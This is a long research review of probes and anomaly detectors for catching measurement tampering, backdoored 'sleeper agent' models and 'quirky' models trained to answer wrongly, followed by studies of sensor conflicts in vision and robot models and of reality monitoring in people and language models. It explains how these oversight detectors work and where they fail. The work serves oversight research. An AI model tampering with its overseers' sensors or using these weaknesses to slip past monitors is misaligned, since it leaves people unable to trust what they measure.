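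A detector that reacts to the possibility of evidence of tampering could also penalise an AI for protecting accurate measurements. If hackers attack the cameras, such evidence might easily have appeared whether or not the AI stops them.

Another structural idea, from mechanistic anomaly detection, is that the measurements agree for different reasons in real and fake positives. An assistant that understands how the model works on trusted cases would examine only the model's calculation for the shine check. In a real positive, that calculation includes the familiar step that represents the diamond, so the assistant can infer that the other checks will pass too. In a fake positive, the shine reading comes from a replaced function, so the assistant can't infer anything about the printout. Nobody has built this assistant, and the idea assumes that the model computes "the diamond is there" once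 and uses it for every prediction, when it might work out each measurement separately.

All these methods also need several measurements that would be reliable if nobody interfered with them, which may be impossible to build for most important tasks. A power company can check an AI-run plant by metering its output, its fuel use and the supply to its customers. But there are no similar measurements for whether a research programme is heading in the right direction, or whether a policy will still look wise in ten years.

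Roger and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their approach covers only short-term, concrete outcomes that people can judge clearly. In AI alignment research, for example, they say even perfect tampering detection might miss poor work. They still think these outcomes cover many of the tasks people will want from AI. The disagreement depends partly on how many, and the benchmarks can't settle that because every dataset comes with its measurements already built.

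### Training two classifiers to disagree

Daniels and colleagues tried to do without the untrusted measurements. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers to give the right answer on the trusted set. The truth and the measurements always match there, so the classifiers might still learn slightly different rules. ACE then looks for untrusted cases in which they already disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently.

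For each untrusted text, ACE multiplies classifier A's probability of "no" by classifier B's probability of "yes". It selects the texts with the highest products and trains A to output "no" and B to output "yes" on them. Repeating this should turn A into a detector of the true outcome and B into a predictor of the measurements. ACE does not also train on the opposite pairing, "yes" from A and "no" from B, because the measurements in these datasets can be positive when the true outcome is negative, but almost never the reverse.

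ACE came within 0.01 of the inconsistency probe's AUROC on the vault. On the stories, it did worse than that probe but substantially better than the simple baselines. Since ACE doesn't need contradictory measurements, it might still work on an AI that never leaves a failed tampering attempt behind.

The method needs an assumption about how often the two rules disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum disagreement rate at 10 percent of untrusted cases, and about 10 percent of those cases were fake positives. Developers facing unknown tampering would have to estimate this rate. The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as the style of a story, as long as both get the trusted cases right.

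### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Other experiments replace the tampered measurement with a model trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The researchers trained models to answer questions accurately if the prompt began with "Alice" but to use an unreliable rule if it began with "Bob". Probes on the models' middle layers could often recover the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one.

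The team also tried to detect Bob's way of answering without any examples of it. They trained probes at every layer to predict the model's answers to easy questions from Alice, then looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs on harder questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's rule well. This is a simple statistical form of mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center hoped to explain a model's normal internal activity, whereas this method only looks for unusual activity.

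A detector could score well on this test just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made that harder by using 16 names for each way of answering. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. In nearly every dataset, the extra names made detection harder or did not improve it.

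One of their simplest detectors measures how far a hidden state x is from the trusted ones, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If trusted activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 16 has a distance of 3. With many numbers, the distance also uses their covariance to account for which ones normally rise and fall together, so a combination can be unusual even if every number in it is ordinary.

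On Mistral 7B, an open language model, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.87, according to EleutherAI's earlier write-up of the project. A more complex detector that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94. Johnston and colleagues found that the same complex detector averaged only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Developers could realistically have the test questions when reviewing a batch of past behaviour, but not when they need to stop an anomaly the first time it occurs.

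Even for a single model, scores varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. In the earlier write-up, the distance detector scored at least 0.988 on most of the Mistral datasets but did poorly on science questions, sentiment and logical inference. In the science dataset, nearly all the easy questions happened to have the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even a normal test question would look unusual. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 on every dataset outside arithmetic and close to chance on many.

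No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Combining several seems unlikely to help much, because the datasets that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. Johnston and colleagues left out cases in which the model had failed to learn Bob's behaviour. This was reasonable, since there was no anomaly to find, but the averages therefore cover only anomalies strong enough to change a model's answers.

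The detectors responded more to how the model was answering than to whether its answer was wrong. The complex detector on Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.96 on questions where they would differ. An alarm therefore doesn't show that an answer is false, and someone would still have to work out what was unusual about it.

Probes have worked much better on other modified models. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt makes them act harmfully. One probe, built from a single pair of examples in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful, identified the prompts that would trigger harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Johnston and colleagues adapted the approach by training a probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, but it averaged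 only 0.64 on the quirky models in the earlier write-up. The two probes used different examples, but the results suggest that success on one kind of deliberately altered model is a poor guide to success on another.

### What the models can see

In all four of Roger and colleagues' datasets, the model reads information that reveals the tampering. For example, a vault program includes the line that replaces the shine function, and a story describes the fake bank website. The model therefore doesn't have to work out from a false reading that something is wrong. In the frozen camera case, however, the picture contains no description of the freeze, so the robot has to find evidence of it elsewhere.

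The vault benchmark therefore better represents an AI that tampers with its overseers' sensors, since such an AI knows what actions it is taking. A high score shows that researchers can recover information about the tampering from a model that has read about it, but not that a model with a faulty sensor would have that information.

Even as a test of detecting AI tampering, the benchmark is mild, because the researchers wrote the tampering actions themselves and no AI was trying to avoid the detectors. A large language model could probably solve some of the datasets if asked directly, as GPT-4 did when it supplied the true labels for the stories. Roger and colleagues used smaller models trained to predict measurements as an analogy for a future AI that knows things people can't check. They don't expect direct questions to work reliably on such an AI, because it might answer with what people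 would believe.

EleutherAI ran one exploratory experiment in which the model's own input was misleading. It applied the distance detector to image classifiers given adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. The detector identified these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in a classifier built to resist such changes.

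## What probes of multimodal and robot models find

A VLM with a faulty camera usually gets no description of the fault, unlike a model that reads the vault programs. Unless the image looks damaged, the VLM has to detect that the image contradicts something else, such as the text of the question or what it learned in training. Researchers have studied such contradictions by probing VLMs, but in most of their experiments the image is correct and the other source is wrong.

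### Image, text and stored knowledge

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that reason in writing before they answer. The tests used photographs with misleading descriptions, generated images that defy common sense (such as a boat sailing on desert sand), and questions that list false explanations for something the model may have learned correctly.

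A conflict in the input doesn't necessarily affect the model's reasoning, so the researchers also looked for the places where it did. Given a picture that contains blue apples, the model R1-Onevision lists blue among the colours of the fruit, then writes that the apples are red and concludes that the picture has no blue apples.

To find such places, the researchers had GPT-5 split 7,522 reasoning traces into about 155,000 short claims and label each as supported or as one of three types of conflict: image against text, image against stored knowledge, or text against stored knowledge. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at each token. The probe separated each label from the others with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. The signal was strongest in the middle to late layers, around 15 to 22 of 28 in the two smaller models and 30 to 39 of 40 in the larger one.

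In another analysis, the probe missed 46.6 percent of the conflict tokens. This is compatible with the high AUROCs, for which the researchers scored each claim by its highest-scoring token. If the four tokens of "the apples are red" get conflict probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the claim scores 0.9 and ranks above most supported claims, even though three of its four tokens count as misses. AUROC also measures only ranking. A conflict token with a probability of 0.4 may outrank nearly all ordinary tokens and still count as a miss, because the probe gives "no conflict" a higher probability.

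The token figures are more relevant to a monitor that runs while the model writes, since GPT-5 won't have marked where each claim begins and ends. The probe also flagged 11.3 percent of tokens that involved no conflict. If 5 percent of tokens involve a conflict, about the rate in these traces, only one in five flagged tokens would be correctly flagged.

It's also unclear what the probe detects. GPT-5 labelled the models' own text, and for two of the three conflict types it was told to mark claims that contradict the image or accept a false statement. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise that the model is writing something false, which a model can do without representing that two sources disagree. Three people checked about a tenth of the labels and agreed closely with one another, but their agreement doesn't change what GPT-5 was told to label.

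The probe also distinguished the types of conflict very well, but each type came from a different set of questions with its own format. For example, the questions about strange images asked for a four-step answer, while the ones about false explanations listed the explanations. A probe could tell these apart by format alone. Tang and colleagues argue that the results are not an artefact because they hold for all three models, but all three received the same formats, so the shortcut would have worked on each.

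### Pushing a model towards one source

Tang and colleagues also tried to change which source the models followed. They used three methods:

- **Contrast:** compare the model's predictions with the real image and with a blank one, then exaggerate the difference.
- **Steering:** add a fixed direction to the hidden state, calculated from the average difference between two kinds of text, such as text with and without conflicts.
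- **Probe guidance:** take the five most likely next tokens and favour those that the probe expects to lead to a conflict-free state.

These methods worked much better when they pushed the model towards the source that was correct in the benchmark. That source was the image in both kinds of image conflict and stored knowledge in the third kind of conflict. Probe guidance towards the correct source reduced clear errors by about 30 percent, as judged by a separate language model. Pushing towards the other source mostly had little effect or made the answers worse.

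Tang and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in tendency to treat some sources as more reliable, and that this tendency is easier to strengthen than to reverse. This is plausible, since most of the claims the models wrote were already supported. But the methods probably also contribute to the difference. The contrast method is designed to strengthen the image's influence, and the probe was trained to recognise false claims, so using it to promote a false source works against its training.

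The paper also reports that probe guidance reduced the share of conflict tokens from 10 to 2 percent in one model, on questions where the text contradicted the image. The same probe both chose the tokens and counted the conflicts, so this result is much weaker evidence than the judge's.

With a broken camera, the model would need to move away from the image, and moving in that direction hardly worked. The experiment didn't include such a case, because the image was right in every conflict that involved one.

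### Attention heads that settle the conflict

An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from other tokens into the one being processed. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that determine whether a VLM follows the image or its stored knowledge.

The models had to complete unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without an image, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17 percent and "sun" rose to 26 percent. Across 436 such examples, the usual word was still more likely than the pictured word 27 percent of the time.

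The researchers estimated which of the two words each head favoured by converting its output directly into scores for words. They used this approximate method to choose candidates for testing from LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads, taking the 20 that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured word. The heads favouring the pictured word directed 61 percent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 percent for those favouring the usual word.

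They then changed how strongly these heads attended to the image and the text. When they weakened the image's influence and strengthened the text's, the model favored the usual word 74 percent of the time. The opposite change reduced this to 16 percent. In Gemma 3, the usual word's share rose from 18 to 83 percent, although the paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 24 percent. The same changes to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

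When the researchers suppressed the image heads' attention to the image, the models answered ordinary questions about which objects were in a picture just as accurately as before. Removing the image entirely reduced their accuracy to chance. These results suggest that the heads matter for conflicts in particular rather than for seeing in general, which makes the earlier result more convincing.

This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. But the researchers chose which source the model should favor, and they didn't test whether the heads respond to how reliable the image is. A natural next experiment would be to tell the model that the camera has been returning pictures from another room, then measure whether these heads give the image less weight.

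### Failing to see or failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture can come from a bad image, an unfamiliar object or a missing fact, and each calls for a different remedy. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these causes with four questions:

1. Does the model recognise the thing in the picture? It has to say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones.
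2. If it doesn't, did it recognise the thing before the researchers degraded the image?
3. If it does recognise the thing, does it answer the original question correctly?
4. If its answer is wrong, does it get the answer right once the question names the thing?

For example, one model places a picture of Mukden Palace in Beijing, and the follow-up shows that it misperceived the image, mistaking the palace for the Forbidden City. Another model correctly recognises a pale tussock moth but doesn't know where the species comes from. It says the moth is native to the east coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia.

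The researchers ran these tests on four VLMs, using nearly 7,000 questions about people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They then trained a probe for each decision on hidden states from before the model began its answer. The table shows the best probe's result for each decision, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Where it read the hidden states | Score | Score from guessing |
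|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or unrecognised | End of the image | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unfamiliar thing | End of the image | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, after recognition | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Missing fact or one the model failed to retrieve | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. Unlike with AUROC, the score expected from guessing depends on how common the positive cases are, so the 86.7 for recognition is less impressive than it looks.

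The probes detected failures to perceive the image most easily at the end of the image, and upcoming wrong answers more easily at the end of the prompt. They were worst at identifying why a model would get a fact wrong. They could often predict the error, but could barely distinguish a missing fact from a failure to connect the fact to the picture.

Vo and colleagues then used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. GPT-5 repaired the image, identified what it showed, rewrote the question to include the name the VLM had given, or supplied relevant facts. The VLM answered again, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, including from 6 to 46 percent for Qwen3-VL on plants and animals.

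Most of this improvement probably reflects GPT-5's help more than the probes. The gains are measured against no help, and in most settings the largest share came from questions for which GPT-5 supplied facts. A comparison in which GPT-5 supplied facts for every question would show how much the choice of remedy mattered. An external probe predicted the failure and another model provided the remedy, so the VLM didn't diagnose anything itself.

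### Predicting a robot's failure

Robot models produce less text for researchers to study, so a probe can be especially useful. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T. The probe is a small recurrent network. At each step, it takes in the average hidden states for the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and it can also use information from earlier in the episode. It estimates whether the robot is going to fail and which of ten kinds of failure is most likely, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object.

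The researchers used Gemini to label videos of the runs with when and how each failure happened. They trained the probe only on states up to the moment of failure, because later states would train it to recognize a task that had already failed instead of what leads to failure.

The probe's score reflects how many failures it caught in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40 percent. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of episodes would score 20. The probe scored between 48 and 75 on new attempts at tasks from its training and between 26 and 48 on tasks it had never seen. On those new tasks, it beat all the alternatives in four of six settings, but its score of 26 on a real robot is close to random. The probe was also worse at classifying failures on new tasks. On the real robot, its first guess at the type of failure was 171 percent more accurate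 than always naming the most common one when the task was familiar, but only 8 percent more accurate when the task was new.

The researchers also illustrated how the alarms could be used. In one run, the probe predicted a missed grasp, the system paused the robot, and an outside controller moved the gripper towards a mushroom. The robot then continued and picked it up. The researchers did not measure how often this works.

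None of the ten kinds of failure is a sensor fault. The scene camera's view was partly blocked in half of the episodes on one benchmark, but the labels record only what went wrong with the task. If a blocked camera made the robot miss a cup, the correct label was "grasp failure". Podolinsky and colleagues' probe can therefore warn that the robot is about to fail, but it can't identify the camera as the cause.

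### What else a probe might be reading

The blocked cameras also make the probe's score harder to interpret. Both robot models rarely fail on the original version of that benchmark, so most of the failures probably came from episodes with a blocked view. If 100 of π0.5's 110 failures did, a detector that checked only whether the camera was blocked would catch 91 percent of failures, with false alarms in 38 percent of successful episodes. It would score about 47, close to the actual probe's 48 on new tasks from this benchmark. The probe scored 75 on familiar tasks, so it had learned to detect more than the obstruction there, but much of its success on new tasks could come from detecting the obstruction.

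Vo and colleagues' best result has a similar problem. To create failures caused by bad images, they added blur, noise and other damage until the model stopped recognising the picture. They compared these with undamaged pictures of things the model didn't recognise. A probe could classify nearly all the pictures correctly just by detecting damage, even if it couldn't tell whether the damage caused the failure. Including equally damaged pictures that the model still recognises, or damaged pictures of things it didn't recognise even before the damage, would make the test more informative.

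*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes a probe that uses the features passed from the vision side of the model to the language side to predict which of two outcomes an adversarial image will have. The probe had an AUROC of 0.86. It still scored 0.63 on the features of the unaltered images, where there was no manipulation to detect, so some of the higher score may come from properties of the picture that make it easy or hard to disrupt.

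The paper concludes that the language side determines the outcome, because internal measurements for the two groups diverge around layers 15 to 18 of 28. But if a probe can predict the outcome from earlier features, those features must already contain much of what determines it.

### Information that goes unused

Even if a probe reads the right information, the model may not use it. In *ProbeAct*, the probe's readings of object positions stayed stable while the robot model moved the gripper to the wrong place. The researchers had to add software to compare these positions with the robot's movements, detect empty grasps and correct the robot's course.

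*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) examines models that silently correct altered words when copying text from images. The hidden states for the altered and original words were almost identical up to layer 12 but diverged from layer 16 on, and some layers gave the altered word extra attention. The paper says the model noticed the change but failed to act on it. That may be right, but a difference in hidden states is weak evidence of noticing, because replacing one ordinary word with another would also change the hidden states.

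The clearest comparison between the information probes can read from a model and the information the model uses comes from systems that follow an object through a video. In *DISTRACT*, Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five such systems that also accept a written description of the object. They ran the same videos with the correct description, a neutral instruction, an unrelated description, and a description of a competing object. They also degraded the images in four ways, at increasing severity.

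Probes could distinguish the correct description from the competing one in four of the five systems, but the descriptions reliably affected tracking in only two. In one system, UVLTrack, probes could distinguish the descriptions at 14 of 25 processing stages, but the difference had no reliable effect on which object the system followed.

The two responsive systems showed another mismatch, in that probe scores were a poor guide to where to intervene. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar took runs in which the competing description had led a system to the wrong object, and inserted hidden states from runs with the correct description. In JointNLT, inserting them at an early stage redirected the system towards the right object in all 23 cases. The same swap had much less effect at the stage where the probe worked best.

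However, the early swap didn't work significantly better than inserting states from an unrelated description. Removing the misleading description may have been enough, without the system using the content of the correct one. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) used a similar control on a small Qwen model that had to choose a valid set of items despite an attractive decoy. When the researchers inserted states early, those from the matching input without the decoy restored correct answers more often than unrelated states did. Inserting them in a later layer helped little.

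Information in a model's hidden states can also lose its influence on the model's behaviour as the image gets worse. Under the strongest blur, a probe of JointNLT's hidden states could still tell the descriptions apart slightly better than chance. But how strongly those states favoured the right object over its competitor no longer predicted which of the two the system followed.

Researchers can't usually probe closed models, but a model's behaviour can show that information was available to it. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired 499 strange images with false text that supported the ordinary, wrong answer. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9 percent correctly when it received the image and text together. Its accuracy was 84.2 percent when one call described the image without the text and a second call compared that description with the text. Including the text in the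 first call reduced this to 63.7 percent. So GPT-5.1 could get much of the relevant information from the image but often failed to use it when the text came at the same time.

This depends on the model and the text. Kimi-K2.5 did slightly better when the first call saw the text. GPT-5.1 answered 68 percent correctly without any separation, on a smaller set for which GPT-4o wrote the false text. Lai and Huang also told the second call to favour a confident description of the image over the text. That was right in their test, where the image was always correct, but with a faulty camera it would make the model more confident in the error.

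### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would give the model identical camera readings and vary only the evidence about their cause. Suppose a block starts on the right side of a table, with weight sensors under both sides. The prompt says a technician has just tested the weight sensors but not the camera.

| Camera now shows | Weight sensors now indicate | Best explanation |
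|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | The block moved |
| Left | Right | The camera is wrong |
| Right | Right | Nothing changed |
| Right | Left | The block moved and the camera is wrong |

The first two rows use the same image, and so do the last two. A probe for camera faults therefore can't succeed by detecting blur or an unusual scene. It also can't succeed by using the weight sensors alone, because each weight reading appears once with a fault and once without.

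A linear probe can't even succeed by adding the two readings together. Let c be +1 if the camera shows left and −1 if it shows right, and let w be the same for the weight sensors. The probe's score from these two numbers would be

s = αc + βw + k

The two rows without a fault score α + β + k and −α − β + k, and the two rows with a fault score α − β + k and −α + β + k. Both pairs average k, and the probe's AUROC is 0.5 whatever the values of α and β. The probe can do better only if the model has already combined the readings in its hidden state. A large network may produce some such combinations by accident, so researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and check that the probe does much worse there.

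This would show that the model represents a disagreement, but not that it attributes it to the camera. In half of the trials, the prompt should therefore say that the technician tested the camera and not the weight sensors. The readings would be the same, but the weight sensors would be the likely source of any disagreement. That change should affect a probe for "the camera is wrong" but not a probe for "these readings disagree".

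The researchers would then test the probe on a kind of fault it hadn't seen. They could train it on frozen cameras and test it on a camera that shows the wrong room, then on a database that returns an old number. If the probe had learned only the details of one fault, its score would fall towards 0.5. If it still worked on the new faults, the model would more likely have a general representation of an unreliable channel, similar to the variable c that engineers add by hand to represent a sensor's condition.

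Finally, they would change the hidden state along the direction the probe had found. When the camera works, adding the direction should make the model report a camera fault and check the block's position some other way. When the camera is wrong, removing the direction should make the model rely on the picture again. A random direction of the same size should have neither effect. The model's answers about the weight sensors should also stay the same. If they change, the intervention may just have lowered the model's confidence in everything.

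No published study appears to have combined these steps. *DISTRACT* comes closest to the matched design, since it keeps the video fixed and varies the text. But its text describes which object to follow and gives no evidence about whether the camera is working. TRAPSBench included an intervention and a test on new scenes, but its videos were accurate.

The simulated robots with frozen cameras would be a good place to try the full test, because researchers can control the camera, the objects and the arm's readings separately. If a linear probe found nothing, the researchers would also have to check whether the model's reports and actions differ between the matched cases, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

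## How people track the source of information, and how language models compare

People also have to work out whether something in their heads came from the world. Someone who clearly remembers locking the front door may only have imagined it. Source monitoring is psychologists' term for judging where information came from. Reality monitoring is the part of it that separates what people perceived from what they imagined, thought or said themselves. Researchers have recently adapted some experiments from this field for AI models.

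### Memories without labels

The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed the source-monitoring framework, the main theory of how people judge where a memory came from. It holds that people infer the source from what the memory contains, because memories don't come labelled with their source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news story. If you remember how it sounded but no pictures, you probably heard it on the radio. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. People can also check a doubtful memory more deliberately, for instance by looking for a train ticket or asking someone else who was there.

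The inference goes wrong when the cues are misleading. In an earlier experiment, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were later more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice.

Garrison and colleagues tested 45 people on familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either received both words or had to supply the second one themselves. Later, given only the first word, they had to say whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never met the pair before. They were worse at identifying the source of their own words when the task used headphones than when it used a screen. The framework predicts this, because inner speech resembles a voice more than it resembles print. Weak memories can't explain the result, since participants recognised their own words as familiar more often than the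 ones they had been given (90 against 83 percent).

Participants more often mistook words they had come up with themselves for words they had perceived than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of coming up with a word, so when they don't remember any, they assume the word came from outside. Patients with schizophrenia tend to make more source errors even when they recognise the items as well as other people do. This suggests that judging the source is a separate step from remembering the item.

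### Real pictures that people took for imagination

Reality monitoring also applies to what people are seeing now. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while a hidden projector showed faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed that they were looking at real pictures.

This experiment is hard to repeat, because people who learn that real pictures may appear start to look for them. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) avoided this problem by showing each person a real image only once. In each of ten trials, participants looked at flickering noise on a screen, imagined a tilted pattern of stripes, and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or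 at a right angle to them. Participants then reported whether there had been real stripes on the screen.

If the brain keeps imagination and perception apart, it shouldn't matter whether the imagined stripes tilt the same way as the real ones. If the brain discounts input that matches what the person is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should miss matching stripes more often. If the two signals mix, imagining the same stripes should make the real ones seem stronger.

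The results from 272 participants supported mixing. Of those who imagined matching stripes, 41 percent said the stripes were real, compared with 25 percent of those who imagined the other tilt. In the matching group, people who said "real" also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (3.1 against 2.2). The people who said "real" might have mistakenly rated the real stripes instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with only noise on the screen. People who wrongly reported stripes also rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

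In the model that fits these results, the brain adds the two signals and compares the total with a threshold:

S = V + αX, and the person judges the stripes real if S > T

V is the strength of the imagery, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, α is a weight, and T is the threshold. If α is 1, T is 2.5 and there is no noise, imagery with a strength of 2 falls short of the threshold, so the person correctly takes it for imagination. Faint real stripes with the same tilt as the imagined ones and a strength of 1 bring the total to 3, so the person says they are real. If the real stripes have the other tilt, the model has a separate total for each tilt, 2 and 1, and neither reaches the threshold. But the person would take imagery with a strength of 3 for real stripes even with nothing on the screen.

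Perky's result may have been a fluke in a small sample. Dijkstra and Fleming also suggest that the threshold may depend on the circumstances. People in 1910 rarely saw projected pictures, so imagination was the more plausible explanation for an object on a bare wall, which is a difference in prior odds under the odds rule. The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to, since 59 percent of the people who imagined matching stripes in 2023 still said the real ones were imaginary.

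In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) tested whether people feel less sure when their imagination is misleading them. Participants completed many trials, and this time they knew that real stripes would sometimes appear. Imagining matching stripes made them more likely to say that stripes were present. If they had known that their imagery was responsible, they should have been less confident in those answers, but their confidence shifted along with the error. When asked at the end whether imagining had affected their answers, participants showed some awareness that it had, but this awareness was unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. Some of the models that looked at damaged street scenes had a similar problem, because they could name the damage when asked but kept answering as before.

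### Why imagination is hard to keep separate

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, trace the problem of telling imagination from perception to how imagination works. Somebody who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it. The brain could run this simulation in a complete duplicate of its perceptual system, which would prevent confusion but waste a lot of neural tissue. Copying only the image of the couch wouldn't work, because an image doesn't show how the couch would move. Reusing the perceptual system lets the simulation use everything the person has learned about how objects move, but the same activity can then come from either the eyes or the imagination.

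No single cue reliably shows whether a person is perceiving something or imagining it. Imagination usually has less sensory detail than perception, but the difference depends on the task. Imagining is often deliberate, but images also come to mind unintentionally, and people also control their attention when they look at real things. The brain therefore has to combine several imperfect cues. A vision-language model (VLM) has a somewhat similar problem, because its language model processes the image, the text and the words it has already generated in the same layers.

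Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposes that the brain learns to make this distinction in the way some image-generating networks learn. One part, the generator, simulates sensory data. Another part, the discriminator, tries to tell the simulations from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. If real and simulated examples are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives an input x this probability of being real:

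D(x) = P(x | real) ÷ [P(x | real) + P(x | simulated)]

D is 0.75 for an input that is three times as likely to come from the senses as from the generator. If the generator becomes perfect, D is always 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess. In Gershman's account, people experience an input as real if the discriminator accepts it. This would explain why they seem to see detailed wallpaper at the edge of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail, but not behind their heads, even if they are sure it continues there.

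Gershman calls the psychological part of the proposal speculative, but brain imaging offers some support for a dedicated mechanism. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) pooled nine imaging studies and found that part of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, is active when people judge whether they saw or imagined something. The finding held only with a lenient statistical threshold.

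### Asking language models which words were theirs

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a word-pair task to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials the prompt contained both words and the model had to copy the second, while in others it contained only the first and the model had to generate the second. The model then had to classify the second word as external or self-generated and rate its confidence.

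When the question came straight after the pair, all six models identified their own words every time, though the word was still in the text in front of them, which makes the result less impressive. Their accuracy on given words varied. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right 94 percent of the time when all the steps came in one message and 100 percent when they came in separate messages. The smallest Gemma model was right only 48 percent of the time with separate messages. Some errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the given one, so the question of where "the second word" came from had no clear answer.

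In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. They now attributed given words correctly in 66 percent of cases and their own words in 48 percent. This gap could mean that the models remembered given words better, but a bias towards answering "from outside" would also produce it. A model that always gave that answer would score 100 percent on given words and 0 percent on its own. One version of the larger Gemma model came close to this, getting every one of its own words wrong in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback.

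The effect of feedback supports this reading. Without feedback, the models averaged 76 percent on given words and 38 percent on their own words. When the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right, they averaged about 57 percent on both. The overall average barely changed, so feedback mostly removed the bias without making the models better at telling the sources apart.

The models differed widely around that average. Llama 3.3 could distinguish the sources fairly well even without feedback, and improved a little with it in the shorter runs. The smallest Gemma model started to reverse its answers, calling its own words external and the given words its own. It must have had some information about the source to be wrong so consistently. Feedback also made the models worse at copying the given words.

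After the delay, confidence depended mainly on the model and had almost no overall relationship to whether the answer was right. In the shorter runs with feedback, Llama 3.3 tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Ranjan and colleagues note that people are also about equally sure of their right and wrong answers about words they supplied themselves.

The comparison with human memory is imperfect because the delay did not erase the conversation. A model could in principle have looked back to see whether the prompt contained one word or two. But Ranjan and colleagues left the input length limit at the software's default, so if a long run exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the model would have had to guess. The test also covered only two families of open models, and stronger models might do much better.

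### Planting a thought

A correct answer about a word may come from rereading the conversation, so it doesn't show that a model has access to its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access in Anthropic's Claude models by planting concepts in their activations. To plant a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt to talk about that word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector while the model answered a different prompt. In that second prompt, Lindsey explained that an experimenter might inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one.

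Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported one. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

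The explanation in the prompt seems to have helped a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept.

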